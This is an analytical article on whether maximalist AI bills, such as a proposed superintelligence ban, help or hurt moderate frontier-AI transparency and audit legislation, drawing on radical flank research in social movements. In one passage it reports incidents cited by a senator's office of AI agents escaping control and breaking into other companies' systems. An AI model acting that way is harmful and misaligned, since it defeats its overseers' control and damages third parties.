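# Radical flank effects of maximalist AI bills on moderate safety legislation

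## What a radical flank effect is and how a draft bill could cause one

A radical flank effect is the effect that a movement's radical flank, the part with visibly more extreme demands or methods, has on its moderate part. The effect is positive if the radical flank's presence improves the fortunes of a moderate group or proposal and negative if it worsens them. Sociologists developed the idea to explain protest movements, including American campaigns for civil rights, women's rights and labour rights. The same question now arises over laws on artificial intelligence (AI), where some advocates and legislators want to license, halt or ban the most advanced systems, while others ask for published safety plans, incident reports and audits.

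The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect. His encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* describes it as an interaction between radicals, moderates and third parties outside the movement that changes the moderates' reputation and effectiveness. On this definition, how radical a group is depends on how much legitimacy outside audiences grant to its aims, rhetoric and tactics, and audiences can differ. A bill with prison terms for AI developers may look extreme to a committee chairman and sensible to some engineers. Several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed such a bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

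Before Haines's work, Jo Freeman used the phrase "radical flank" in a 1975 study of the American women's liberation movement. She applied it to revolutionary women's groups that could make other feminist organisations look respectable by comparison. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, summarise her finding that lesbian and socialist feminists increased the bargaining power of mainstream bodies such as the National Organization for Women. Haines then studied the civil rights movement in a 1984 article and a 1988 book. Many people at the time believed that Black militants had done the moderate organisations more harm than good. According to Morgan's (1990) review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines tested that belief against the organisations' outside funding and disputed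 it.

### The AI bills in question

A maximalist draft here means a proposed law that would require permission to train advanced AI, let the government halt that training, or ban it, often with criminal penalties. A moderate bill mainly requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo audits.

The American sequence begins in 2024, when the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model bill (text for lawmakers to adopt) that would have required a federal permit for the most advanced AI systems. That September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier developers; a year later he signed a lighter one, SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) calls the first state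 requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the federal FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency, audits and incident reporting, followed on 23 July 2026. On 3 September 2026 the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, announced a "forthcoming" bill by Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules. They presented the bill on 23 September.

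Most research on radical flanks concerns groups and protests, so applying it to a draft bill needs some care. Chenoweth and Schock list three respects in which scholars call a group radical: its methods, the extent of the change it seeks, and its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. A maximalist draft has a radical agenda (what a group demands) but not radical tactics (how it presses the demand), because drafting legislation is a very conventional form of political action. The difference matters because Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, attribute the positive effect in their experiments to tactics rather than agenda.

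It is also unclear whether all these bills belong to one movement. The Center for AI Policy came out of the same AI safety community as many supporters of the state bills. The ban bill comes from the progressive wing of Congress, while the FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte of California. Chenoweth and Schock, who study armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns, count both flanks that emerge from within a campaign and flanks outside it. The ban bill is best understood as an outside flank of the FRONTIER Act. An outside flank can still affect a moderate bill, but an audience has less reason to group the two.

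### Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

People who say that a radical proposal "opened up space" for a moderate one, or "poisoned the well", are making a causal claim. It compares two states of the world. Let Y(1) be the support that a moderate bill receives when the maximalist draft exists, and Y(0) the support that the same bill would have received over the same period had the draft not existed. Then:

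radical flank effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The effect is positive if the result is above zero and negative if it is below. For any bill that had a maximalist draft beside it, researchers can observe only Y(1) and have to estimate the counterfactual, Y(0).

A simple before-and-after comparison of support combines the draft ban bill's effect with that of everything else that happened in the meantime. The FRONTIER Act began with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance. Suppose, hypothetically, that it had 25 by the end of 2026. If other events would have brought it to 15 without the draft, the flank effect is plus 10 cosponsors. If they would have brought it to 30, the effect is minus 5, even though the number of cosponsors grew fivefold.

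A frightening incident can lead one legislator to propose a ban and another to support audits without either influencing the other, and there were major incidents in 2026. In its announcement, Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent cases in which AI agents had escaped control and broken into other companies' systems. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that earlier in September, ten House members of both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing similar incidents.

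Cause and effect may also run the other way. Simpson and colleagues point out that observational data generally cannot show whether a radical flank is a cause or a consequence of a moderate group's success. Activists may turn to radical methods because a moderate group is winning the public's attention and they need to stand out. Moderates may also soften their demands to set themselves apart from an unpopular flank. Both patterns could plausibly occur among bills. For example, an advocacy group might publish a maximalist draft because it thinks a transparency bill that is about to pass is too weak. A later reader who saw the draft followed by the law would credit the draft with a success that was already under way.

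Defining "without the draft" is also difficult. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders' call for a pause on advanced AI as a renewed demand and his call for a ban as new, the first by a prominent American politician. The sensible counterfactual for the ban bill is therefore a Congress in which Sanders still campaigns for a pause. Comparing the bill with a Congress that has no critics of AI development would overstate its effect.

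A testable claim about a radical flank effect specifies the draft bill, the moderate bill, the outcome, the audience, the period, and whether the effect is positive or negative. For example, "Between 3 September and 31 December 2026, the ban bill increased the number of House members who sponsored the FRONTIER Act." This claim would be much less credible if the new sponsors had committed themselves before 3 September, and also less credible if related bills gained sponsors at the same rate. The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how that draft was split into separate bills, on subjects that include research funding, cybersecurity and teacher training. Few people would compare a teacher training grant with a ban on superintelligence, so the sponsor counts of these bills can be used to roughly estimate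 how many sponsors the FRONTIER Act would have gained from general interest in AI alone. The estimate is rough because a ban bill could draw attention to every AI bill at once.

An estimate near zero needs similar care. Chenoweth and Schock give three reasons why a flank might have no detectable effect: it may help in some cases and harm in others, it may help and harm equally within a single case, or the result may depend on other factors altogether. For a bill, the second would mean that a draft won over some legislators and frightened away as many others. An advocate would want to know that, because moderates might be able to keep the gain and reduce the loss by presenting their bill differently.

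### Which outcome, and which audience

"Support" for a bill can mean at least five things. The bill can seem reasonable, gain sponsors, pass, survive a veto, and keep its strength, meaning that the obligations in the final text resemble those in the first. A bill can achieve some of these without the others. Removing an audit requirement may attract sponsors but weaken the bill, and a governor may still veto a bill that both chambers pass.

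Chenoweth and Schock make a related criticism, arguing that older research often confused short-term goals with final outcomes. Haines counted outside funding as a benefit to the civil rights movement. They accept that funding and attention matter, but note that a movement can gain both and still suffer politically later. For AI bills, a good poll result or a favorable editorial is a similar early step, and claims about enactment need separate evidence.

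Whether the effect is positive or negative also depends on which bill is considered. For three years, the package that includes the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, state laws on how developers build AI models. Saxena reports, citing the office of its co-author Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If a maximalist draft helped such a package pass, the effect would be positive for the federal bill but could well be negative for the state laws. Some safety advocates would count the whole result as a loss. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) lists AI safety advocates, civil society groups and labour groups among the critics of the preemption provision.

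Five audiences control different parts of these outcomes: the public, legislators, executives (governors and the president), companies, and donors. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarises an analysis of animal advocacy that recommends researchers look at government, the public and the corporate world separately, and this advice also suits legislation. Simpson and colleagues concentrate on the public because they reason that protesters first win public support, which then changes politics, though they allow that movements can also press institutions directly. For technical legislation, direct pressure is probably more important. Few voters will have heard of either the draft or the moderate bill, whereas a legislator's staff may be reviewing both. Presidents and governors get involved late and may already have fixed views. The Los Angeles Times notes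 that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight before Sanders and Casar wrote their bill. A draft can hardly affect whether an executive signs the moderate bill if the executive has already decided.

### Six channels

A maximalist draft could affect a moderate bill through six channels. For each channel, the table lists who reacts, the likely direction of the effect on the moderate bill, the evidence a researcher could expect to find in the record, and another cause that would leave much the same evidence.

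| Channel | Who reacts | Direction | Trace in the record | Another cause of the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Legislators and members of the public who compare the two texts | Positive | Supporters or reporters present the bill as the milder alternative; survey respondents who see both texts rate the bill as less extreme | Sponsors tend to call their own bill modest in any case |
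| Association | Legislators, governors and members of the public who group the two texts | Negative | Opponents name the draft when they attack the bill; sponsors deny a connection; a veto message or speech cites the draft | Opponents would have called any AI law extreme |
| Attention | Reporters, committee chairs, voters | Usually positive | More coverage, hearings and sponsors for the moderate bill soon after the draft appears | An AI incident or a new model in the same weeks |
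| Mobilised opponents | Companies, investors, trade associations, hostile politicians | Negative | New lobbying, campaign spending or preemption proposals that cite the draft | Opponents had planned the campaign earlier |
| Acceptance of a mild law to avoid a harsh one | Frontier developers | Positive for passage, uncertain for strength | A company drops its opposition after the draft appears and gives the harsher rules as its reason | Companies want one national rule in place of several state laws |
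| Money | Foundations and individual donors | Either | Gifts to moderate groups rise or fall after the draft appears | Giving to the whole field is growing or shrinking |

Contrast and association both work through perception, and Simpson and colleagues connect them with two effects that psychologists have long studied, contrast and assimilation. In a contrast effect, the moderate bill looks less extreme when people compare it with the draft. In an association effect, people's dislike of the draft spreads to the moderate bill. Both effects require people to have heard of the draft, so the first step is to establish whether the legislators who decided on the moderate bill knew that the maximalist one existed. Simpson and colleagues also suspect that contrast is more likely when people encounter the two close together in time, and assimilation when they encounter them further apart.

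Whether radicals help or hurt moderates can depend on how the moderates and their opponents behave. In *Are You One of Those Women?*, McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015) studied how organised women in Texas worked for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. This is one of the closer precedents for a bill because the outcome was a legal text. Chenoweth and Schock read the study as showing that conflict within the movement helped, because moderate factions could publicly distance themselves from radicals and then appeal to political elites. Evidence of the same effect in AI legislation would be a sponsor telling colleagues that a transparency bill is not a licensing bill, followed by votes from colleagues who had worried about licensing. Opposition leaders can instead tie the moderates to the radicals, which Simpson and colleagues expect to cancel a positive effect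 and, in the extreme, to produce a negative one.

An attack that names a maximalist draft shows that opponents found the draft useful, but not that it lost votes for moderate legislation. Companies and politicians who oppose regulation have an interest in making ordinary rules sound extreme, and without a maximalist draft they could point to an open letter or a speech. Evidence of lost votes would have to include legislators who changed their position after the attack or gave the draft as their reason. A draft could also do harm because its text is careless or its drafters do not understand the legislative process. A badly written moderate proposal would do the same harm, so it would be a mistake to blame the radical demand.

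Press comparisons do not always help the milder bill, either. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards institute publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, compared the two bills and stressed that the guidelines are voluntary and that the ban offers a much stronger check on companies. Readers who already want strict rules may conclude that the milder bill is inadequate. Contrast with a stricter bill makes a bill look less extreme, but whether that wins support depends on what the audience already wanted.

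The attention channel can work even if nobody compares the bills' texts. A dramatic proposal gives reporters a story and other politicians a reason to take a position, and some of that interest reaches bills that were already waiting. It can also use up committee time or news coverage that the moderate bill would otherwise have had. This effect is particularly hard to identify in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times describes potential presidential candidates hurrying to publish AI plans in the weeks before the ban bill's text appeared; Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his the day before. Some of them may have been responding to Sanders's first announcement, but they may equally have been responding to the same incidents as he was.

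In the next two channels, people who dislike the draft act on that dislike. Opponents may decide that it is safest to fight every AI bill. Chenoweth and Schock describe a harsher version of this in their own field, where radical action provokes repression of all challengers, including moderates. The legislative equivalent would be a lobbying campaign or a preemption law that treats audits the same as bans. Comparing dates is the best way to check whether a draft could have provoked such a reaction. According to Mondaq, the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 states that it authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. The order shows how firmly the administration rejected licensing, but it cannot be a reaction to the ban bill, which came three months later. Earlier drafts could have contributed if officials knew of them.

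Companies may instead prefer a mild law now to a harsh one later. Suppose the mild law would cost a company m, the harsh law would cost it h, and the harsh law has a probability p of passing. If accepting the mild law removed the threat entirely, the company should accept whenever m is less than p × h. A ban on a developer's main line of research makes h enormous, so even a small p could matter: if h is a hundred times m, any p above one per cent is enough. The argument is weakest in assuming that the mild law removes the threat. If the harsh bill would be just as likely to pass afterwards, the company gains nothing by conceding. There are parallels in US labour history. Chenoweth and Schock cite historians who argue that collective bargaining and the eight-hour day became negotiable only after more radical socialist unions had mobilised.

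Even so, the ban bill would be a weak threat for now. The Los Angeles Times considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on lesser rules. Companies also have another reason to accept federal transparency rules, because these could provide a single national standard in place of separate state ones. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience in mid-September that disclosure and third-party auditing were already drawing support from both large developers and safety advocates. The threat of a ban and the prospect of a single standard explain this equally well. Stronger evidence for the threat would be a company that opposed audits before a maximalist draft appeared, supported them afterwards, and had little to gain from preemption. Such a company would also have good reason to bargain over the details, so the threat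 may help a moderate bill pass but also weaken it.

Haines measured the effect on groups' funding. Morgan lists the sources Haines counted as outside income: individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, government and various social organisations. A donor alarmed by a radical draft may give to a moderate group as the responsible alternative, or may stop funding work on the subject. A donor who admires the draft may move money away from the moderates. Any effect on a bill would come later, through the staff and lobbyists the money pays for. The evidence also comes late, because American non-profits report their income in annual tax filings. The filing that covers a gift made in autumn 2026 may not appear until late 2027, well after the votes the gift could have influenced.

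## What experiments and past movements lead one to expect

Research on radical flanks gives little reason to expect a maximalist draft to greatly help or harm public support for a moderate bill. In the best-known experiments, a radical group raised support for a moderate one by using property damage and intimidation. Varying only the radical group's demands barely changed support for the moderate group. The participants were ordinary people judging protest groups, so the results are a weaker guide to how legislators respond to a bill. Historical studies cover outcomes closer to politics, such as money, press coverage and campaign success, but the effect of a flank can seldom be separated from that of other events at the time.

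### Demands and tactics tested separately

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments, one on the animal rights movement with 1,116 participants and one on the climate movement with 1,656. Each participant first read about a flank group, which had either a moderate or a radical agenda and used either moderate or radical tactics. They then read about a moderate group and rated it. The description of the moderate group was the same for everyone, so any difference in its ratings beyond chance must come from the version of the flank group that participants had read about.

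In the animal rights study, the flank group with a moderate agenda wanted better conditions on factory farms and lower meat consumption, while the one with a radical agenda wanted people to stop eating or using any animal products. Activists with moderate tactics marched peacefully and held teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. In the climate study, the moderate agenda was a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and buildings, and the radical agenda was an end to all fossil fuel use within one year. Activists with radical tactics damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

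Radical tactics increased support for the moderate group in both studies. On the seven-point scale of the animal rights study, support for the moderates averaged 5.25 among people who read about radical tactics and 5.01 among those who read about moderate ones. On the 100-point scale of the climate study, the averages were 73.15 and 69.31. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants in the climate study who read about radical tactics were also somewhat more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions (53.13 against 48.88). The gain did not depend on whether participants were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

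Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. In the climate study, people who had read about radical tactics rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical (14.94 instead of 19.14) and identified more with the group. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them, so the evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. People may, for example, identify with a group because they already support it.

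A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either study. It led people to identify with the moderates a little more in the animal rights study, but not in the climate study. Participants noticed the radical demands and strongly disliked them. In the animal rights study, the radical agenda cut support for the flank group itself from 4.46 to 2.53, a larger fall than radical tactics caused (3.94 to 2.99), yet support for the moderate group stayed about the same. A poll showing that voters dislike a ban on advanced AI would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that the ban bill hurts a transparency bill.

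A draft bill is part of a movement's agenda, not its tactics, so these experiments' results on radical tactics don't support the claim that a ban bill makes an audit bill look reasonable.

### How large an effect the experiments could have missed

"No significant effect" can mean that an effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it. Readers can estimate which applies from the published averages for the four versions.

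| Flank group's tactics | Flank group's agenda | Support for moderates, animal rights study (7-point scale) | Support for moderates, climate study (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

For the climate study, the effect of agenda is the difference between the average of the two radical-agenda rows and the average of the two moderate-agenda rows:

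(70.19 + 72.80) / 2 − (68.44 + 73.52) / 2 = 71.50 − 70.98 ≈ 0.5 points

Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27.8 points. If the four groups of participants were equal in size, the standard error of the difference is 2 × 27.8 / √1,656, or about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2.2 to +3.2 points. An agenda effect as large as the 3.8-point tactics effect looks unlikely, but the data are consistent with a gain or loss of two points, which might matter in a close contest over a bill.

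The row with moderate tactics and a radical agenda most resembles a maximalist draft. In both studies, support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the all-moderate row, by 0.22 points on the seven-point scale and 1.75 points on the 100-point scale. Again assuming equal groups, the margins of error are about 0.28 and 3.8, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. These figures show no sign of harm but fall well short of showing a benefit, particularly as Simpson and colleagues did not set out to test this comparison.

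The climate study varied the flank group's agenda less than its tactics, but this explains little of the gap between their effects. Between the moderate and radical versions, participants' ratings of how radical the group was rose by 26 points for its agenda and 46 for its tactics. If support for the moderates had responded in proportion, an agenda difference as large as the tactics difference would have produced an effect of about 0.9 points instead of 0.5, which is still small.

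It is harder to say whether the result applies to people who work on legislation. Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than agendas because tactics are actions a group has already taken, while stated agendas are often written to make the group look good. They offer this explanation for the general public, as distinct from committed activists. A legislator probably sees a bill with sponsors and a number as more than a statement of intent, because a committee could take it up. Legislators might therefore react more strongly to a radical bill than survey participants do to a radical mission statement, but the experiments don't show whether that reaction would make them more or less supportive of moderate bills.

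The experiments also differ slightly from the case of AI bills, because participants who did not read about a radical flank read about another moderate organisation instead. The equivalent in Congress would be replacing a ban bill with a second transparency bill rather than removing it. Any second proposal, radical or moderate, might affect how people see the first.

As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments left out a long delay and a hostile campaign, either of which could weaken or reverse a positive effect. Participants read about both groups within minutes, whereas months can pass between the news of a maximalist draft and a vote on a moderate bill. No opponent told them that the two groups were really the same. Even so, the climate data contain slight evidence of an association effect, in which dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates, even where the overall effect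 was positive. Radical tactics led participants to think that other people supported the moderates, and once the researchers accounted for this belief, the remaining direct effect on support was negative.

### Later experiments disagree

A team independent of Simpson's found a similar result in one country but not the other. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) gave 485 people in the United Kingdom and 455 in the United States an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third a peaceful main group appeared beside a smaller violent one. The British article was about a university's decision to offer less sustainable food at its events, and the American article was about a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county. The demands were the same in every version, so the experiments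 tested only the effect of tactics.

In the British study, support for the peaceful main group rose from 3.36 to 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the smaller group was violent, a gain of half a standard deviation. In the American study, it rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which was not statistically significant. The contrast there mainly reduced support for the violent group, which was 1.91 alongside a peaceful group and 2.70 alongside another violent one.

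Dasch and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the American and British results differed. The American article said that the two groups had once been a single organisation and had split over tactics, while the British article gave no such history. The American sample may also have been too small. Americans who sympathised with environmentalism supported the peaceful group significantly more when it appeared alongside a violent one, but unsympathetic Americans did not. Nearly all the British participants were sympathetic, with only 6.8% scoring at or below the midpoint of the scale, and this may have made the British result look stronger. However, the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic Americans was not itself significant, so it is best treated as a hypothesis.

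If later work confirmed the point about shared history, it would suggest that the Center for AI Policy's model bill was a less useful contrast to the state safety bills than a ban proposed by politicians with no connection to those bills' sponsors would have been.

The British study also conflicts with the usual explanation that a radical group makes a moderate one look less extreme. Participants rated the peaceful group as slightly more extreme when it appeared beside a violent one (2.32 against 2.08), yet supported it more. Dasch and colleagues attribute the added support to participants identifying more strongly with the group. If so, a moderate proposal might benefit because people want to side with the reasonable party in a dispute, even if their view of the proposal's content hasn't changed.

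Sebastian Kane, a Stanford researcher, considered repeating the American study but found it impractical, because he calculated that detecting an effect that small would take about 615 people per group, roughly four times the number that Dasch and colleagues had used. He instead repeated the British study with 127 Americans and published the result himself. *Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) found no effect on support for the peaceful group, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations and a 95% interval of roughly −0.32 to +0.38. That interval excludes the British gain of 0.50 but includes the 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Kane's participants were American and less conservative than the original British sample, so the British result may be real but not extend to people like them.

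A much larger experiment provides stronger evidence against a general positive effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation*, a preprint, reports a preregistered survey experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Treatment groups learned of a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The experiment found no evidence that extreme actions increased support for a more moderate climate group. Compared with a control group, people who learned of extreme actions were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of climate policies, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These declines were larger when the protest was more extreme.

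The loss of support for policies is especially relevant here because a moderate AI bill is a policy, not an organisation. Simpson and colleagues also asked about climate policies and found no loss from radical tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a similar result from Nylund and colleagues, who had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the United Kingdom read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. Extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider climate movement or for climate action. The French sample was more than eleven times the size of these two combined, so it could better detect a modest loss. The studies also differed in country and in the details of the protests, and it is not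 yet clear which of these differences matters.

These later results all concern tactics, and they make a positive effect of radical tactics less certain than it seemed in 2022. The experimental evidence on radical demands still comes from a single pair of experiments. For a draft bill, the estimate of 0.5 points, with a margin of 2.7, remains the most direct experimental evidence.

### Just Stop Oil and a real campaign

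Experiments can make people read about a group they would otherwise ignore, so a study of a real protest shows more of what happens when people learn about a group through the news. Social Change Lab, a protest research group, learned in advance that Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, planned to block the M25 motorway around London from 7 to 11 November 2022. It commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November and the same people again from 14 to 21 November. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 answered the second. Markus Ostarek and colleagues published a journal version of the study in 2024.

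The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, an established environmental organisation. Support for it rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. More importantly, people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased between the two surveys also tended to support Friends of the Earth more and identify with it more. Social Change Lab interprets this as a positive radical flank effect.

The effect is small even at face value. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points between the surveys, and each additional point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point total rise in support, so something else would have to explain the rest. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) likewise judge in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* that surveys around real events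 have supported the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

The study also cannot fully establish cause and effect. The United Nations climate conference COP27 ran from 6 to 18 November, almost exactly the same period, and may have raised interest in every climate organisation. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, and that a general rise in concern should have increased both. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because people who followed the news closely that fortnight could have learned more about both organisations without changing their minds about policy. The researchers also acknowledge that their first survey asked about both groups together, which may have prompted respondents to compare them.

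The results are again less encouraging for policies, and so for a bill, than for organisations. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil went with slightly lower support for climate policies, though the relationship was not statistically significant. There were also signs of polarisation, as people who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to become more favourable to climate policies and others less favourable. The evidence for this was clear in comparisons of people's overall levels of awareness and support, but not in changes between the two surveys. A maximalist AI draft with a similar effect could leave average support for a moderate bill unchanged while making it harder to recruit sponsors from the sceptical party.

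Berglund and colleagues studied Just Stop Oil from March 2022 to March 2025, using press coverage and opinion surveys. The group won far more coverage than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace, but newspapers mostly reported its conduct. Articles that mentioned it fell most often under the subject of civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action. Almost as many fell under tennis as under climate change, because activists had disrupted Wimbledon. The group still made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue and forced politicians to take positions on them. Berglund and colleagues conclude that it did not turn the public or policymakers against the UK's net zero policy, but they consider its effect on support for the climate movement more ambiguous.

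A draft bill could be more useful than a motorway blockade for drawing attention to policy, because it contains little besides its demands and a reporter who covers it has to describe what it would do. It may attract far less coverage than a blockade, but a larger share of that coverage will probably concern policy. But Berglund and colleagues also observed the government and right-leaning newspapers trying to connect Just Stop Oil with the opposition Labour Party. Opponents can try to connect a ban bill with supporters of moderate bills in the same way, even if its sponsors behave conventionally.

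### What the history of movements can and cannot show

Haines's study of the civil rights movement is the best-known historical evidence for a positive effect. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), an online magazine about protest, his article, which covers 1957 to 1970, examined donations to seven major civil rights organisations. Social Change Lab summarises the result as an influx of money from white donors to moderate organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) while more radical Black organisations were active. Its summary counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radical organisations, but whether a group is considered radical depends on the period and the groups it is compared with.

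Organisations recorded donations at the time, so the study does not rely on what people later remembered or claimed. The cause of the increase is less certain, because marches, court rulings and violence against activists could have encouraged both radical action and donations. The radical organisations differed from the moderate ones in their tactics as well as their demands. Even if they did cause the increase, Haines's figures cannot show that radical demands alone would have been enough.

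Chenoweth and Schock studied political success instead of money. They compared 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, some of which took place alongside an armed struggle, and found that an armed flank had no significant overall effect on whether the nonviolent campaigns succeeded. Campaigns with an armed flank tended to have lower participation, which could have reduced their chances. But Dasch and colleagues point out that low participation may itself drive desperate activists to violence, so the comparison cannot establish cause and effect. The overall result weakens the general claim that radicals help moderates succeed, although an armed struggle is very different from a draft bill.

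Dasch and colleagues list other studies whose results vary with the outcome measured. In one favourable example, Shuman and colleagues (2022) estimated that conservatives supported the main policy goals of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests more where nearby protests had been a mixture of peaceful and violent. Results for votes and public discussion tend to be less favourable. Wasow (2020) found that violent protests shifted public discussion from civil rights towards social control and led more white Americans to vote Republican. Farrer and Klein (2022) found that the Green Party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had taken place nearby.

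In most of these studies, places with and without radical action may have differed already, so the comparisons are open to the same doubts as Haines's. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) were better able to identify a cause because they studied an unexpected riot, during anti-austerity protests in Barcelona, which a change in opinion was less likely to have produced. They found that the riot reduced support for the movement. But all of these studies concern violent or destructive action.

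The closest historical match to a maximalist draft comes from the American climate debate, where the radical flank was also a demand. *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse* (Schifeling and Hoffman, 2019) studied the campaign by the writer Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org for universities to sell their investments in fossil fuel companies. The study used software to map which issues and people appeared together in texts about climate change, and how those connections changed as the campaign entered the debate. The campaign's demand made limited progress, but policy ideas that had been marginal in the United States, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy.

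Supporters of a maximalist draft hope for this pattern, and it can be consistent with the experiments, in which radical demands made almost no difference. Simpson and colleagues required every participant to read about the moderate group, so they could measure changes in how people judged it but not in how many people heard of it. A radical demand might barely change opinions of a moderate proposal and still bring it more coverage. If demands work this way, evidence of a positive effect from an AI draft should appear in press coverage and hearings before polls.

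Schifeling and Hoffman could not observe the same debate without McKibben, though, and other events also influenced it. Hurricane Sandy struck the north-eastern United States in 2012, and governments spent the following years negotiating the Paris Agreement of 2015. Both gave journalists reasons to write about climate policy. The outcome also came early in the policy process, as a carbon tax became more respectable in public discussion but Congress did not enact it.

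## How far apart the drafts and the moderate bills are

On paper, the gap between the maximalist drafts and the state transparency laws is wide enough for a contrast effect. The drafts would make AI developers stop or wait for permission, while the state laws let them continue if they publish safety plans and report incidents. The FRONTIER Act is harder to place because it is mainly a transparency and audit bill, but it would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model and make some violations crimes.

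### The maximalist drafts

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced the group's draft Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act on 9 April 2024. The draft would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to issue permits for advanced AI and monitor the hardware that runs it. The agency would also have had emergency powers to deal with imminent threats. The draft would have made developers who broke the rules civilly and criminally liable, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

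The group followed its 2024 draft with a Responsible AI Act of 2025, which it described as setting "critical testing requirements for advanced AI systems". This version was narrower and centred on tests rather than permits. A testing law can still work as a licence if models that fail cannot be released, but the 2024 text is the clearer example of a maximalist draft.

The second American draft would stop construction instead of training. On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he proposed with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. According to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would immediately halt the building and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety review, workers' protections, community approval and the environment. During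 the halt, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre and could use inspections and subpoenas to check the figures. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable laws. It is partly a labour and environmental measure, but according to a forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, it opens with warnings from AI executives and researchers and cites a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development.

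The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest, because it adds a licensing system to its permanent ban and temporary pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports, from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (individual calculations). It would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

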